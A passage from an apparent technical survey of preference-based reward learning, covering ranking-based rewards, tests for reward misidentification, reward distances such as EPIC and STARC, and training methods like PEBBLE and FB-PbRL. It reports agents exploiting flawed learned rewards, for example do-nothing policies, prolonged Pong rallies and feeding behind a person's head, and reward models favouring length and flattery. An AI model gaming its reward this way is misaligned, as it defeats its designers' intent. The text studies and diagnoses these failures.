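|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −13.3 | −11.9 | −42.7 | −5.6 |
| Feeding | −153 | −45 | −27 | 129 |
| Itch Scratching | −57 | −68 | −47 | 248 |
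| Lunar Lander | −5,496 | −6,272 | −747 | 179 |

In Reacher, the largest dataset produced the most accurate reward but the lowest true return, although the success rate rose from 4% to 10%. Results in Feeding improved steadily but remained far behind. The larger datasets came from the same process as the smaller ones, so they mostly added more of the same kinds of behaviour.

Performance improved steadily with network size only in Feeding with the largest dataset. In Reacher with the same amount of data, performance first rose with network size and then fell below that of the smallest network. With 780 pairs, larger networks did worse.

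A few wrong labels also made the policies much worse, even though the learned reward's accuracy on new pairs stayed high. The simulated judge sometimes confused runs with similar returns, which made fewer than 3% of the labels wrong. In these experiments, a reward with 99.5% accuracy could lead to worse behaviour than one with 98.5%.

Missing features caused the clearest failure. In Feeding, when the reward network had no information about the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded in only 4% of runs. A policy trained on the true reward with the same limited inputs succeeded in 99%, so the robot could do the task without information about the food. The reward network needed that information to explain the judgements.

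Reward learning failed on the Itch Scratching task even when the network had every input it needed. Performance improved greatly only after Tien and colleagues added a feature that recorded whether the robot had just made a scratching movement. This result supports writing some features by hand, at least when the relevant event depends on several measurements at once.

### Holding out whole trajectories

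The most basic test is to fit the reward to part of the ranking and check its predictions on the rest. The designer must hold out whole trajectories rather than random pairs or segments. T-REX cuts all its segments from 12 games, so a random split would put parts of every game in both the training set and the test set. The network could then pass the test by memorising each game's rank, without learning what made a game good.

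With 12 runs, a designer can fit the reward to 11, predict where the remaining run belongs in the ranking, and repeat this for each run. If the encoder was trained on the ranking, the designer has to retrain it each time without the held-out run, because its features would otherwise contain information about that run's rank. Runs recorded from almost identical policies should also be held out together.

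This test detects memorisation and overfitting. A reward with 64 features can fit any order of 12 runs perfectly, but if the order were random, it would do no better than chance on the test. The test misses errors that appear only in behaviour unlike the ranked runs. The rewards studied by Tien and colleagues still failed despite at least 93% accuracy on separate trajectories.

### Better runs and runs of equal length

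A designer can test how well a reward extrapolates by plotting predicted against true returns for runs better than any in the ranking, as Brown and colleagues did for T-REX. If the reward has learned only what separates terrible runs from poor ones, its predicted returns may stop rising, or even fall, once the runs become good. Without a true reward, the designer can ask the judge to rank a few expert runs and check whether the predicted returns follow that order.

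The plot covers only the behaviour in the chosen runs. An agent that gets better at earning the true reward will rarely produce the strange behaviour that a faulty reward encourages. Variation in starting states can also distort the plot. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) compared two rewards that lead to the same best policy in a task where an object moves along a line from random starting points. A distance based on the correlation between the two rewards' returns should have been zero, but was 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1.

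Better runs are often longer, so a learned reward may favour length instead of quality, as T-REX's did in Pong. A designer can check for this by testing the reward on pairs of runs of equal length, or on the same number of steps from each run, and by measuring how often the judge prefers the longer run in the original pairs. If picking the longer run predicts the judge's preferences on the original pairs as well as the reward does, and the reward does no better than chance on pairs of equal length, the reward has probably learned little except length.

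A learned reward can pass this test and still favour staying alive, because a constant added at every step cancels out in comparisons between runs of equal length.

### Scoring known bad behaviour

A designer can also use the learned reward to score simple policies that ought to do badly, such as doing nothing, taking random actions, repeating one action, or moving as fast as possible without approaching the goal. This takes little time because no policy needs training. If any of them scores above the best ranked run, the reward is unsafe to train on. In Seaquest, this test would have caught the do-nothing policy, which scored highly even under the cautious estimate.

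The bad runs should continue for as long as the environment allows, since short samples can hide a small reward that accumulates. But this test only covers bad behaviour the designer thinks of. A designer might think of spinning the arm in Reacher, but is less likely to think of feeding the space behind a person's head.

### Changing one feature at a time

Another test measures how much the reward depends on each feature. For a linear reward, this can be read directly from the weights. For a network, it can be estimated by calculating how the reward changes when one input changes slightly. Tien and colleagues used such calculations to find the bonus for turning speed in Reacher. They also found that in Feeding, the reward for moving the spoon further did not become a penalty, as it should have, once the spoon passed the mouth.

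A small weight can matter if the feature can become large. Suppose the weight on speed is 0.1 and speeds in the ranked runs range from 0 to 5. Speed then changes the reward by at most 0.5 per step in those runs, but a policy that reaches a speed of 200 gains 20 per step. The designer should therefore multiply each weight by the range of values a policy could reach, not just the range in the ranked runs.

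A more direct check is to change a feature that should not matter. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a robot's reward on scenes with two cubes, where the larger cube was always the correct choice. In a task that required picking up a cube, the larger one was always red during training. A network that received images predicted 83% of new comparisons correctly when the colours stayed the same, but only 17% when they were swapped. That is far below chance, so the network had mostly learned to prefer red.

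The designer can also remove a feature and refit the reward. If two features contain almost the same information, removing either one may change little, even when both are irrelevant. Removing a feature also doesn't show whether a relevant feature has the wrong effect on the reward, as in Feeding. No change to the existing features can show that one is missing, and changing features separately may create impossible states, such as a moving arm whose position never changes.

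It can be hard to know which states to examine in a long run. *Learning State Importance for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang and Kashima, 2024) addresses this by learning each state's importance together with the reward. It also proposes testing the importance scores by perturbing the data.

### Measuring the distance between rewards

In a benchmark with a known true reward, a program can compare the learned reward with it directly. Doubling a reward or adding potential-based shaping changes its values but not the best policy, so subtracting one reward from the other would be misleading. The Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), introduced by Gleave and colleagues, removes these differences before comparing the rewards.

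For each move from state s to state s′ by action a, EPIC replaces the reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where γ is the discount factor, E is an average, and the capital letters are states and actions drawn at random. Any shaping cancels out of this expression. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of moves, and the distance is

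√((1 − ρ)/2).

Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, unrelated rewards about 0.71, and opposite rewards 1. Scaling a reward doesn't change the correlation, so it doesn't change the distance.

The test's result depends heavily on which moves the designer includes. Gleave and colleagues tested this in a maze by comparing a reward learned from preferences with one they called Mirage. Mirage equals the true reward except near one distant state, where it is higher than at the goal.

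| Moves used to measure the distance | Learned from preferences | Mirage |
|---|---|---|
| From random actions | 0.069 | 0.017 |
| From an expert | 0.100 | 0.00005 |
| From a mixture of both | 0.057 | 0.397 |
| True return of a policy trained on the reward | −5.6 | −30.4 |

Mirage looked like the better reward on random actions alone and on expert actions alone, because neither often reached the distant state, and the problem appeared only in the mixture of the two. Tien and colleagues found a similar reversal in Reacher or Feeding-style data, where larger networks were closer to the true reward on recorded behaviour (0.210 against 0.233) but further from it on the trained policy's behaviour (0.707 against 0.598).

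Their experiment with wrong labels showed the same pattern. The reward learned from imperfect answers was closer to the true reward on recorded behaviour, but further from it on the behaviour that training produced.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits how much return an optimal policy can lose. The limit is the distance multiplied by 16K/(1 − γ) and by the size of the true reward, where K is at least 1 and grows when the chosen moves cover the policies' behaviour poorly. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, 16K/(1 − γ) is at least 1,600, so the guarantee is useful only when the distance is very small.

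Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances with stronger guarantees. One version uses V(s), the return that a fixed policy, such as random actions, can expect from state s. It replaces the reward for each action with the average of

R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′)

over the states s′ that the action can lead to. Shaping that adds γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward also lowers V(s) by h(s), so the two changes cancel. The program then scales both adjusted rewards to the same size and measures how far apart they are. The researchers prove that a small STARC distance is both necessary and sufficient for a low worst-case loss, relative to the range of possible returns. The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions.

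Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, this STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual loss, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. In a continuous version of Reacher, sampling noise made the estimates much less precise. A reward equivalent to the true one should have had a distance of 0, but the estimate was 0.90. A random reward scored 1.38 and the exact opposite of the true reward scored 1.71, so the estimates still put the three rewards in the right order.

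Outside benchmarks, there is usually no true reward to compare the learned one with. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping rewards learned by different methods or from different data, because a reward that several methods agree on is more likely to be correct. Agreement is weak evidence if all the methods learned from the same ranking, since they could all have learned the same accidental correlation.

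### Why a high policy score is not proof

Training a policy and checking its true score tests the reward only on the behaviour that this policy produces in this environment. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a person prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A above C and C above B. The agent goes to A, as it should. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the state the person likes least.

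*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes a similar case in CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right. An agent that has learned only to run right scores as well as one that looks for the coin, as long as the coin stays there. A policy can also score well despite a poor learned reward, as T-REX's agent did in Q\*bert.

A policy's low score on the true reward doesn't prove that the learned reward is wrong either. In a test with a simulated running cheetah, Tien and colleagues trained one policy on a learned reward and another on the true reward. The first earned 1,237 on the true reward and the second earned 3,447. But the learned reward also scored the second policy much higher, at 816 against 190, so the training algorithm had failed to find that better policy. Scoring both policies under both rewards distinguishes this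 kind of training failure from reward misidentification.

### Asking judges for reasons

A comparison shows which trajectory the judge prefers, but not why. ReCouPLe, a method by Hwang and colleagues, uses preferences that each come with a written reason, such as "the cube is larger". A frozen language model turns the reason into a vector that defines a direction in the space of trajectory features. ReCouPLe splits each trajectory's features into a part along that direction and a remainder. It then trains the encoder so that the first part explains the preference, while the remainder contributes about equally to both trajectories' rewards.

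The test used four cube tasks with images. The larger cube was red in two tasks and blue in the other two. The numbers below are accuracies after the colour swap.

| Task | Trained alone, no reasons | All four together, no reasons | All four together, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 17% | 53% | 96% |
| Push | 61% | 87% | 100% |
| Place | 46% | 83% | 100% |
| Pull | 5% | 59% | 98% |

Reasons helped a great deal, but more than half of the average improvement came from combining tasks in which colour and size were correlated in opposite ways. When the network received measurements instead of images, reasons helped less, and accuracy on the Pull task fell from 91% to 86%.

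Writing a reason for every comparison takes more of the judge's time. In one test, accuracy with swapped colours was 78% when only a quarter of the pairs had reasons, compared with 82% when all of them did and 54% when none did. However, a program generated all the preferences and reasons in that test, and people may give vague reasons or leave out the one that mattered most.

In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Nayak, Shaik and colleagues showed a person 350 pairs of simulated drives over rough ground. For each pair, the person chose the better drive and selected one or more reasons from a list, such as safe clearance or a shorter path. The network learned to predict both the choice and the reasons. They also tested a penalty on large rewards and on abrupt changes between steps, which requires no input from the person. They added the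 learned reward to a hand-written task reward and trained policies on the sum.

The table gives results for the larger of two weights on the learned reward. The last column shows how often three annotators preferred the policy's drives without knowing which policy produced them.

| Reward training | Reached the goal safely | Preferred by annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 65% | 23% |
| Choices and reasons | 68% | 67% |
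| Choices and penalty | 82% | 82% |
| Choices, reasons and penalty | 73% | 80% |

Reasons greatly improved the annotators' ratings when there was no penalty. With the penalty, reasons didn't improve the ratings, and the success rate was lower. At the smaller weight, reasons and the penalty together had the highest success rate, 78%, compared with 75% for the penalty alone. With only four test scenes, these differences may not be reliable. The experiment also didn't test whether reasons prevent the reward from using irrelevant features, so it doesn't contradict the results with coloured cubes.

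### Other remedies

Reward models for language models have similar problems. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) cites evidence that they favour long answers, certain keywords and flattery regardless of quality. It uses sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's internal activity into features, to detect and reduce such shortcuts. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also aims to reduce reliance on length and style.

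*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) adds a penalty to the Bradley–Terry loss. The penalty raised accuracy on a set of difficult chat examples by more than 4% for models of two sizes trained on 70,000 existing comparisons. It requires no extra answers from judges, but the training set was thousands of times larger than a ranking of 12 runs.

Tien and colleagues tried penalising the policy for behaviour that a classifier could distinguish from the recorded runs. This also requires no extra work from the judge, but it made performance worse because the policy found behaviour that scored well on both the reward and the classifier. They think other penalties might work.

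The researchers also tried collecting new comparisons during training. In each of 50 rounds, a program compared ten new trajectories with one another and with the original ones. The learned rewards still predicted comparisons well but produced poor policies. Even with only 40 original trajectories, a human judge would have needed to make 445 comparisons in the first round. They describe this experiment as preliminary, so it doesn't rule out better ways of choosing which trajectories to compare.

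When a designer suspects a particular feature, a targeted comparison takes much less work. If every large cube in the ranking is red, the judge can compare a large blue cube with a small red one. A single reliable answer shows whether size or colour matters more, but the designer first has to notice that the two coincide in the ranking.

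## Training a policy, from a fixed ranking or with continued feedback

After a learned reward passes the available tests, the designer still has to find a policy that earns high reward. They can hold the reward fixed while the policy trains, or keep correcting the reward during training. With suitable features, they can also turn the reward weights into a policy almost directly.

### Training on a fixed reward

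In the two-stage approach, the designer fits the reward to the ranking, freezes it, and gives it to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm in place of the true reward. The judge gives no feedback after the ranking. T-REX trains its agents this way.

As training continues, however, the policy reaches states that none of the ranked runs visited. The learned reward is an extrapolation there, and training pushes the policy towards states where it is too high. Suppose 100 unfamiliar ways of behaving all have a true return of 0, and their predicted returns have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of those predictions will be about 2.5 on average. The agent will prefer that behaviour to a ranked run whose true and predicted returns are both 2. The more unfamiliar behaviour the agent can try, the larger the error it is likely to find.

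Offline reinforcement learning limits this problem by training only on recorded behaviour. The learned reward scores every recorded step, including those in unranked runs. The algorithm then favours actions that led to high returns but avoids those missing from the recordings, where its estimates are least reliable. Pessimistic methods such as the one by Zhu and colleagues serve a similar purpose. An agent trained offline can combine pieces of recorded behaviour in new ways, but it can't discover anything the recordings lack.

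### The loop of 2017

Christiano and colleagues trained the reward and the policy together. The four parts of their method run at the same time.

1. The policy acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the predicted reward.
2. The program picks pairs of clips from the policy's behaviour, each one to two seconds long.
3. A person chooses the better clip, calls them equal, or says they can't compare them, in which case the program drops the pair.
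4. The program refits the reward to all the answers so far.

The changing reward makes the policy harder to train, because behaviour that scored well earlier may score badly later. Christiano and colleagues therefore used algorithms that learn only from newly generated behaviour. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. If the Bradley–Terry model gives an answer probability p, the adjusted probability is 0.05 + 0.9p, which never falls below 5%. One badly wrong answer can then add at most about 3 to the loss, whereas without the adjustment it could add any amount.

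Christiano and colleagues also hid the ends of episodes from the agent, because an episode that stops when the robot falls over already reveals part of the task. Behaviour then no longer affected how long a run lasted. Comparing clips of equal length cannot determine a constant added to the reward at every step, but with run length fixed, that constant could not change the best policy.

On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 human answers per task nearly matched training on the true reward. With 1,400 answers from a program, average results were slightly better than with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it also rewarded behaviour that usually comes before a high reward. In one task, people were told to prefer a four-legged robot that stood upright, and their answers worked better than the program's.

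Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 human answers per game. With 3,300 answers from a program, the agent matched or came close to one trained on the true score in Beam Rider and Pong. In Breakout and Space Invaders, it improved a great deal but never matched that agent. With human answers, the Q\*bert agent failed to get past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking, and the agent did better than a similar one trained on the true score. Each result with human answers comes from a single training run.

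People took three to five seconds per answer, or between 30 minutes and five hours per task, and saw less than 1% of what the agent did. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers for an Atari game would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing. They also taught agents behaviour for which no score existed. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 answers, which people gave in less than an hour.

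### When the answers arrive

In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected all the simulated answers at the start of training, as with a fixed ranking, but kept the number the same, at 700 per robot task and 5,500 per game. Performance was poor. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it played endless identical rallies. The researchers concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training.

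That conclusion is too strong for rankings in general. The early clips came from an untrained policy, so each comparison was between two kinds of aimless behaviour. A ranking of 12 runs, from terrible to decent, contains much more information about good behaviour. T-REX's agents beat the best ranked run in most games without further feedback. But T-REX's Pong agent also learned to prolong games without winning them, which suggests that a better range of runs reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

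Continued feedback doesn't guarantee a good reward either. In the preliminary experiment by Tien and colleagues, 50 rounds of new comparisons still led to poor policies.

### PEBBLE and later methods

The 2017 method wasted a lot of experience because its algorithms discarded old behaviour. It also began by asking people to compare the erratic movements of an untrained robot. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) addressed both problems.

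The PEBBLE agent explores before people give any feedback. During this phase, its reward is the logarithm of the distance between its current state and the k-th most similar state in its memory. This reward is small for familiar states, which have many close neighbours, so the agent looks for states unlike those it has already visited. As a result, the first clips people see are more varied and purposeful.

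PEBBLE also learns from stored experience. Each stored step includes a reward, which becomes out of date whenever the program refits the reward function. If the old function gave a state 5 and the new one gives it −1, an agent trained on the old number will keep returning to that state. PEBBLE therefore recalculates the rewards of all stored steps after each refit. On a four-legged walker, this relabelling improved performance significantly, and the early exploration improved it further.

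On three movement tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 answers from a program performed as well as the same algorithm trained on the true reward. Lee and colleagues' updated version of the 2017 method did not perform as well as its own algorithm trained on the true reward, with either 1,400 or 2,100 answers. On six robot-arm tasks, PEBBLE again performed as well as its algorithm trained on the true reward.

The researchers themselves then acted as judges. They taught a one-legged robot to backflip with 50 answers, compared with 900 in 2017, and a four-legged robot to wave a front leg with 200. Nobody scored the backflips, so the two results may differ in quality. In another test, a two-legged robot trained on the benchmark's hand-written reward got the maximum score by walking on one leg. With 200 human answers, it learned to walk on both. A person can correct such behaviour only after seeing it, and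 a ranking made in advance would have helped only if it happened to include a one-legged walk.

Later work has changed how the agent explores and which clips people see. Yang and colleagues describe RUNE, which rewards the agent for reaching states where several reward networks disagree, and QPA, which shows people behaviour close to that of the current policy. QPA was designed this way because a question can look informative and still not help improve the policy. STAIR pairs clips from the same stage of a task, so that people don't have to weigh a good start against a poor finish.

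### Comparing the two routes

| | One ranking in advance | Continued feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | At most 33 for 12 runs | 50 to 1,400 for PEBBLE's movement tasks; 5,500 for Atari in 2017 |
| Judge's time | One session, often with long runs | Short clips, 30 minutes to five hours, spread over training |
| Behaviour the judge sees | Runs from before training | Also what the policy does now |
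| If the reward is wrong | The designer must notice, then fit and train again | New answers can correct it during training |
| Risk while training | None if the agent learns offline; unsupervised if it acts | The agent acts on a provisional reward, and the judge sees clips afterwards |

Judging a few long runs can take more time than judging many short clips. If each run lasts two minutes and the judge watches both runs for all 33 comparisons, a ranking takes over two hours. At three to five seconds each, 700 answers about short clips take 35 to 58 minutes. Christiano and colleagues report that they collected about a hundred times as many answers as earlier studies that used whole trajectories, but needed less than ten times as much human time.

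With continued feedback, the judge has to be available while the agent trains, which took about a day for an Atari game. Christiano and colleagues asked questions less often as training went on, half as often once the agent had taken twice as many steps. Their contractors answered at uneven rates, which may have concentrated the answers on a narrow part of the agent's behaviour. With a fixed ranking, the judge can finish before training starts, and designers can reuse the same judgements to compare several training methods.

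Neither route removes the risk of accidents on a physical machine. With continued feedback, the judge sees a crash only after it has happened, and most of the agent's behaviour never appears in a clip. PEBBLE's early exploration seeks unfamiliar states before anyone has expressed a preference, which would be dangerous in a car. Training offline from a fixed ranking avoids accidents during training because the agent doesn't act, but any mistakes in the policy first appear when someone uses it.

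A method given only one ranking gets no feedback on the policy it produces. If training finds a way to earn reward that nobody ranked, the method gets no signal that people dislike it. There is also no way to query people about the comparisons on which plausible rewards disagree most, or to repeat a question to check a doubtful answer. A designer can recover some of this with one slow round of feedback, by inspecting the trained policy, adding its runs to the ranking and starting again, as Brown and colleagues did with the do-nothing policies.

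### From weights to a policy

Training a policy from scratch for each new reward is expensive. If the reward is linear in the features, much of this work can be done before anybody chooses the weights. Let ψ(s, a) be the expected feature total if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy. The expected return is

Q(s, a) = w·ψ(s, a).

This is the same identity that gives a trajectory's return from its feature total, applied to future behaviour. Researchers call ψ the policy's successor features. They usually discount later steps by a factor γ, because the agent may act indefinitely.

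Suppose a car can overtake now or stay behind another car. The table gives invented successor features for each action, and the action's value under each of the two sets of weights that fitted the passenger's ranking of three drives. Both sets weight each second in the middle lane at 0.5, but one weights a collision at −6 and the other at −20.

| Action | Seconds in middle lane | Collisions | Value, collision −6 | Value, collision −20 |
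|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake | 7 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Stay behind | 4 | 0.01 | 1.94 | 1.8 |

A program can score both actions under new weights without more driving. In the example, the two sets of weights recommend different actions, so the ranking leaves open which action is better.

Successor features describe only one policy. The table's entry for overtaking is based on the car following that policy afterwards, even if a different policy would score higher under the new weights. To find the best policy for any weights, the program needs a family of policies and the successor features of each.

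### Forward–backward representations

A forward–backward representation learns such a family from recorded behaviour without rewards. A list of numbers z, the task vector, selects one policy from the family. Let M(s, a, s′) be the expected number of future visits to state s′, with later visits discounted, if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows policy z. The value of the action is the number of visits to each state times the reward there:

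Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) r(s′), with the sum running over all states s′.

Storing M for every pair of states would be impossible, so two networks approximate it:

M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(s′) × ρ(s′).

The forward network F summarises where an action leads under policy z. The backward network B summarises a state as a destination, and ρ(s′) is how often that state occurs in the recorded data. Yang and colleagues leave out ρ when they write this formula, but the next step requires it. Putting the approximation into the value gives

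Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z) · Σ ρ(s′) B(s′) r(s′).

The sum on the right is the average of B(s′)r(s′) over the recorded states. It doesn't depend on the current state or action, so the program can compute it once. Setting z equal to this average makes the value F(s, a, z)·z, and the best action in each state is the one that maximizes this product.

Pre-training requires no rewards or judgements. The program draws many task vectors and trains the policy for each to choose actions with a high F·z. It also checks that F and B are consistent over time, meaning that the visits predicted from one state should equal the visit to the next state plus the discounted visits predicted from there.

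### Choosing the task vector from preferences

A ranking doesn't supply the reward r that the average requires. Yang and colleagues solve this by using the backward network's output as the state features, so that r(s) = w·B(s). The task vector is then

z = H·w, where H is the average of B(s)B(s)ᵀ over the recorded states.

Pre-training pushes H towards the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. When it succeeds, z equals w, so the list of reward weights is itself the task vector. For each pair of segments, let d be the average of B over the better one minus its average over the worse one. The program chooses z to minimise

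Σ log(1 + exp(−z·d)), with the sum running over all pairs.

This is the pairwise logistic loss from earlier, with averages in place of totals. It is convex when B is frozen, and z has only 50 or 100 numbers. The vector z is also the list of weights for a linear reward on B, although Yang and colleagues say that their method, FB-PbRL, needs no reward model. FB-PbRL avoids a separate reward network and, in the frozen version, a new round of reinforcement learning for each task.

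In practice, z has a fixed length and is compared only with the direction of each segment's average. This prevents z from growing without limit, and under the published formula it keeps every predicted preference probability at or below about 88%. The search is then no longer convex, because the average of two different vectors of that length is shorter. However, if the best vector would otherwise have been longer, a convex search that only caps the length gives the same answer.

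A fine-tuned version of FB-PbRL continues to train F, B and the policy on the recorded data, concentrating on the current z, and uses the preferences to adjust both z and B. The search is then no longer convex, and the features become specific to one task.

### How well FB-PbRL works

Yang and colleagues tested both versions on 16 simulated tasks, four for each of three robots and four for a point that moves through a maze. The data for each robot and for the maze were five million recorded steps of exploratory behaviour without rewards. For each task, a program compared 2,000 pairs of 200-step segments. The averages below are out of 1,000, and "best rival" refers to whichever of five offline methods had the highest average.

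| Tasks | Best rival | Frozen features | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 313.4 (LiRE) | 423.7 | 621.7 |
| Walker | 253.8 (OPRL) | 533.4 | 762.9 |
| Quadruped | 631.1 (OPRL) | 663.4 | 846.9 |
| PointMass, the maze | 337.5 (OPRL) | 69.1 | 570.8 |

The paper gives the frozen version's average on Cheetah as 344.7, but its scores on the four tasks (207.6, 160.7, 665.9 and 660.4) average 423.7. The paper's average for OPPO, another rival, is also too low, at 200.9 instead of 250.7. Neither correction changes which method comes first.

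On Walker, a linear reward on frozen features gave more than twice the score of the best competing method. On Quadruped the lead was small, and the frozen version scored lower than OPRL on two of the four tasks. OPRL, which fits a reward and then trains offline, was allowed to select its own preference queries, so the comparison did not favour FB-PbRL in that respect.

The frozen version failed in the maze. The features may not have been the main cause, because the same kind of representation averaged 398.5 there when Yang and colleagues used the true rewards of 10,000 steps to choose the task vector. Rewards in the maze are rare, so most pairs of segments probably contained little information about the goal. The recordings also covered the maze unevenly, because every run began in the top-left room. Even after fine-tuning, the score was 6.2 for reaching the bottom-right room, compared with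 926.6 for the top-left.

In another test, a linear fit from the features to the true rewards in the maze had a mean squared error of at most 0.0036, which Yang and colleagues cite as evidence that the features can represent those rewards almost perfectly. But a low error is weak evidence when rewards are rare. If one state in a thousand has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, predicting 0 everywhere gives an error of only 0.001.

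### Fewer pairs, wrong answers and human judges

On Quadruped, reducing the 2,000 pairs to 200 lowered the fine-tuned version's score by only about 10%. This test used 25-step segments, all drawn from the same set of 400. The method also still outscored the competing methods with up to 20% of the answers altered. It is probably robust partly because it has so little to learn from the preferences, since the program has already learned how to move from the recorded behaviour.

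A single short ranking is still much harder to learn from than 200 separate pairs. Twelve whole runs provide only 11 independent differences, too few to determine 50 or 100 numbers. Yang and colleagues' theoretical bound on the loss depends on the direction that the compared segments cover least. With 12 runs, some directions have no coverage, so the bound gives no useful guarantee. Pre-trained features make it easier to find a policy for a given z but don't add information about which z the judge wants.

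In tests with human answers, on two datasets of a robot hand turning a pen with 100 comparisons each, the fine-tuned version scored 70.2 and 89.0. DPPO, a competing method that doesn't learn a reward, scored 76.3 and 75.1, and LiRE scored 4.5 and 14.4. However, Yang and colleagues found that 60% of the human answers in one dataset and 55% in the other contradicted the true reward, so the answers can't explain good performance on that reward. For these tasks, the researchers had added a component that imitates the recorded behaviour, which probably accounts for much of the performance. On a button-pressing task with 200 human comparisons, FB-PbRL succeeded 71.2% of the time and LiRE 70.0%, a negligible difference.

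Fine-tuning also takes a lot of computation. For the four Walker tasks, pre-training took 18.5 hours and fine-tuning took 50, compared with 44 hours in total for OPRL. The tasks share the pre-training, so the pre-training time per task falls as the number of tasks grows. Yang and colleagues report that on Walker, FB-PbRL outperformed the strongest competing method after about an hour of fine-tuning.

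The approach can also use preferences given during training. In a small test on Quadruped, an agent trained this way on experience it collected itself averaged 665.2, against 283.7 for an updated version of the 2017 method. The test did not include PEBBLE, which would have been a more demanding comparison.

### Borrowing answers from other tasks

*PrefO2O* keeps the PEBBLE loop but needs no human answers about the new task. People first give 100 comparisons for each of a few related tasks. The program uses these to train an encoder that turns a clip into a vector, a reward based on that vector, and an autoencoder that compresses the difference between two clips' vectors. Training makes the compressed differences more similar across tasks while still predicting which clip people preferred.

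When the agent starts the new task, the program pairs up the agent's clips and matches these pairs with the labelled pairs from the old tasks. It uses optimal transport, which matches two sets of items so that the total penalty is as low as possible. Here, the penalty is low if pairs that are close together in the new task match pairs that are close together in the old ones. Each new pair takes the majority label of its matches, and the program refits the reward to these labels.

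Borrowed answers can be wrong, so each one has a weight:

(share of matches that agree) × exp(−e / ē),

where e is the error when the autoencoder reconstructs the new pair, and ē is the average error on the old pairs. If 80% of the matches agree and the error is average, the weight is about 0.29. If the error is twice the average, the weight falls to 0.11. Unfamiliar behaviour therefore has less influence on the reward.

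In reported tests on eight simulated tasks, PrefO2O matched or exceeded PEBBLE with correct labels. Transferring between different robot arms reduced performance by only 5 to 15 percentage points. On a physical arm, PrefO2O policies trained in simulation stacked cubes in seven of ten trials and completed a pick-and-place task in six. PEARL, which matches raw trajectories instead of learned vectors, succeeded in two and one, respectively. Ten trials per task give only rough success rates, but the gap between the two methods is large.

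PrefO2O's use of human judgement is closer to a fixed ranking than to continued feedback. Its labels cover the agent's current behaviour, but they all derive from answers people gave before its training began. If the new task allows a kind of mistake that was absent from the old tasks, labels derived from those answers cannot reliably penalise it. The researchers acknowledge that preferences based on entirely new aspects of behaviour remain an open problem.

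### Skipping the reward

Some methods go straight from comparisons to a policy. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) starts from the regret model of Knox and colleagues, in which people prefer segments whose actions are closer to the best available. In a common form of reinforcement learning that also rewards varied behaviour, the best policy takes good actions more often in a precise way. An action's advantage, meaning its value relative to the value of the state, equals a constant α times the logarithm of its probability under that policy. A program can therefore replace the unknown advantage with the policy's own probability and adjust the policy to fit the comparisons. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a similar formula for whole trajectories. If π(A) and π(B) are the products of the probabilities that the policy gives to the actions in A and B,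 then

P(A preferred to B) = π(A)^α / (π(A)^α + π(B)^α).

Suppose the policy gives both of A's actions a probability of 0.5, and B's two actions probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1. With α = 1, the predicted chance of preferring A is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.05), or 83%. If the judge prefers A, training makes A's actions more likely and B's less likely. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) describes a version that measures each action's probability relative to its probability under a reference policy.

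Skipping the reward is an advantage when the comparisons are fixed, the recordings include actions, and the designer needs only one policy for one environment. It avoids reinforcement learning, and there is no learned reward for an agent to exploit. But unlike T-REX, it can't learn from ranked videos that lack actions. Without a learned reward, the designer also can't score unranked runs with it, test it on known bad behaviour or use it to train a different robot. In Yang and colleagues' tests, OPPO and DPPO, which both skip the reward, averaged 247.5 and 242.3 on Walker, about the same as the methods that fitted one. On Quadruped they averaged 569.3 and 309.1, below OPRL's 631.1. Neither is contrastive preference learning, but their scores suggest that skipping the reward doesn't solve the problem of poor recorded data.

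## Reusing the features for other people and tasks

A forward–backward representation can supply a policy for any reward that is linear in its features, so a change of judge doesn't require repeating the compute-intensive training. Reward learning can likewise reuse one encoder, which learns the features from a large body of data, and train only a small reward head for each new person or task.

### One encoder, many reward heads

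Each person has their own weights, but a trajectory's feature total is the same for everybody, so two passengers can disagree about the same drive only because their weights differ. If the encoder is frozen, fitting a new person's weights is the convex problem described earlier, and it doesn't change anyone else's reward.

Sharing features saves the most effort when there are few of them. Suppose a new passenger ranks 12 drives without making mistakes. With three shared features, linear rewards can put 12 drives in 3,852 different orders and 13 drives in 5,436. Once the passenger has ranked 12, a thirteenth drive could therefore go in an average of 1.4 places. With 64 features, it could go in any of the 13 places.

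| | 3 shared features | 64 features |
|---|---|---|
| Weights to set for a new person | 3 | 64 |
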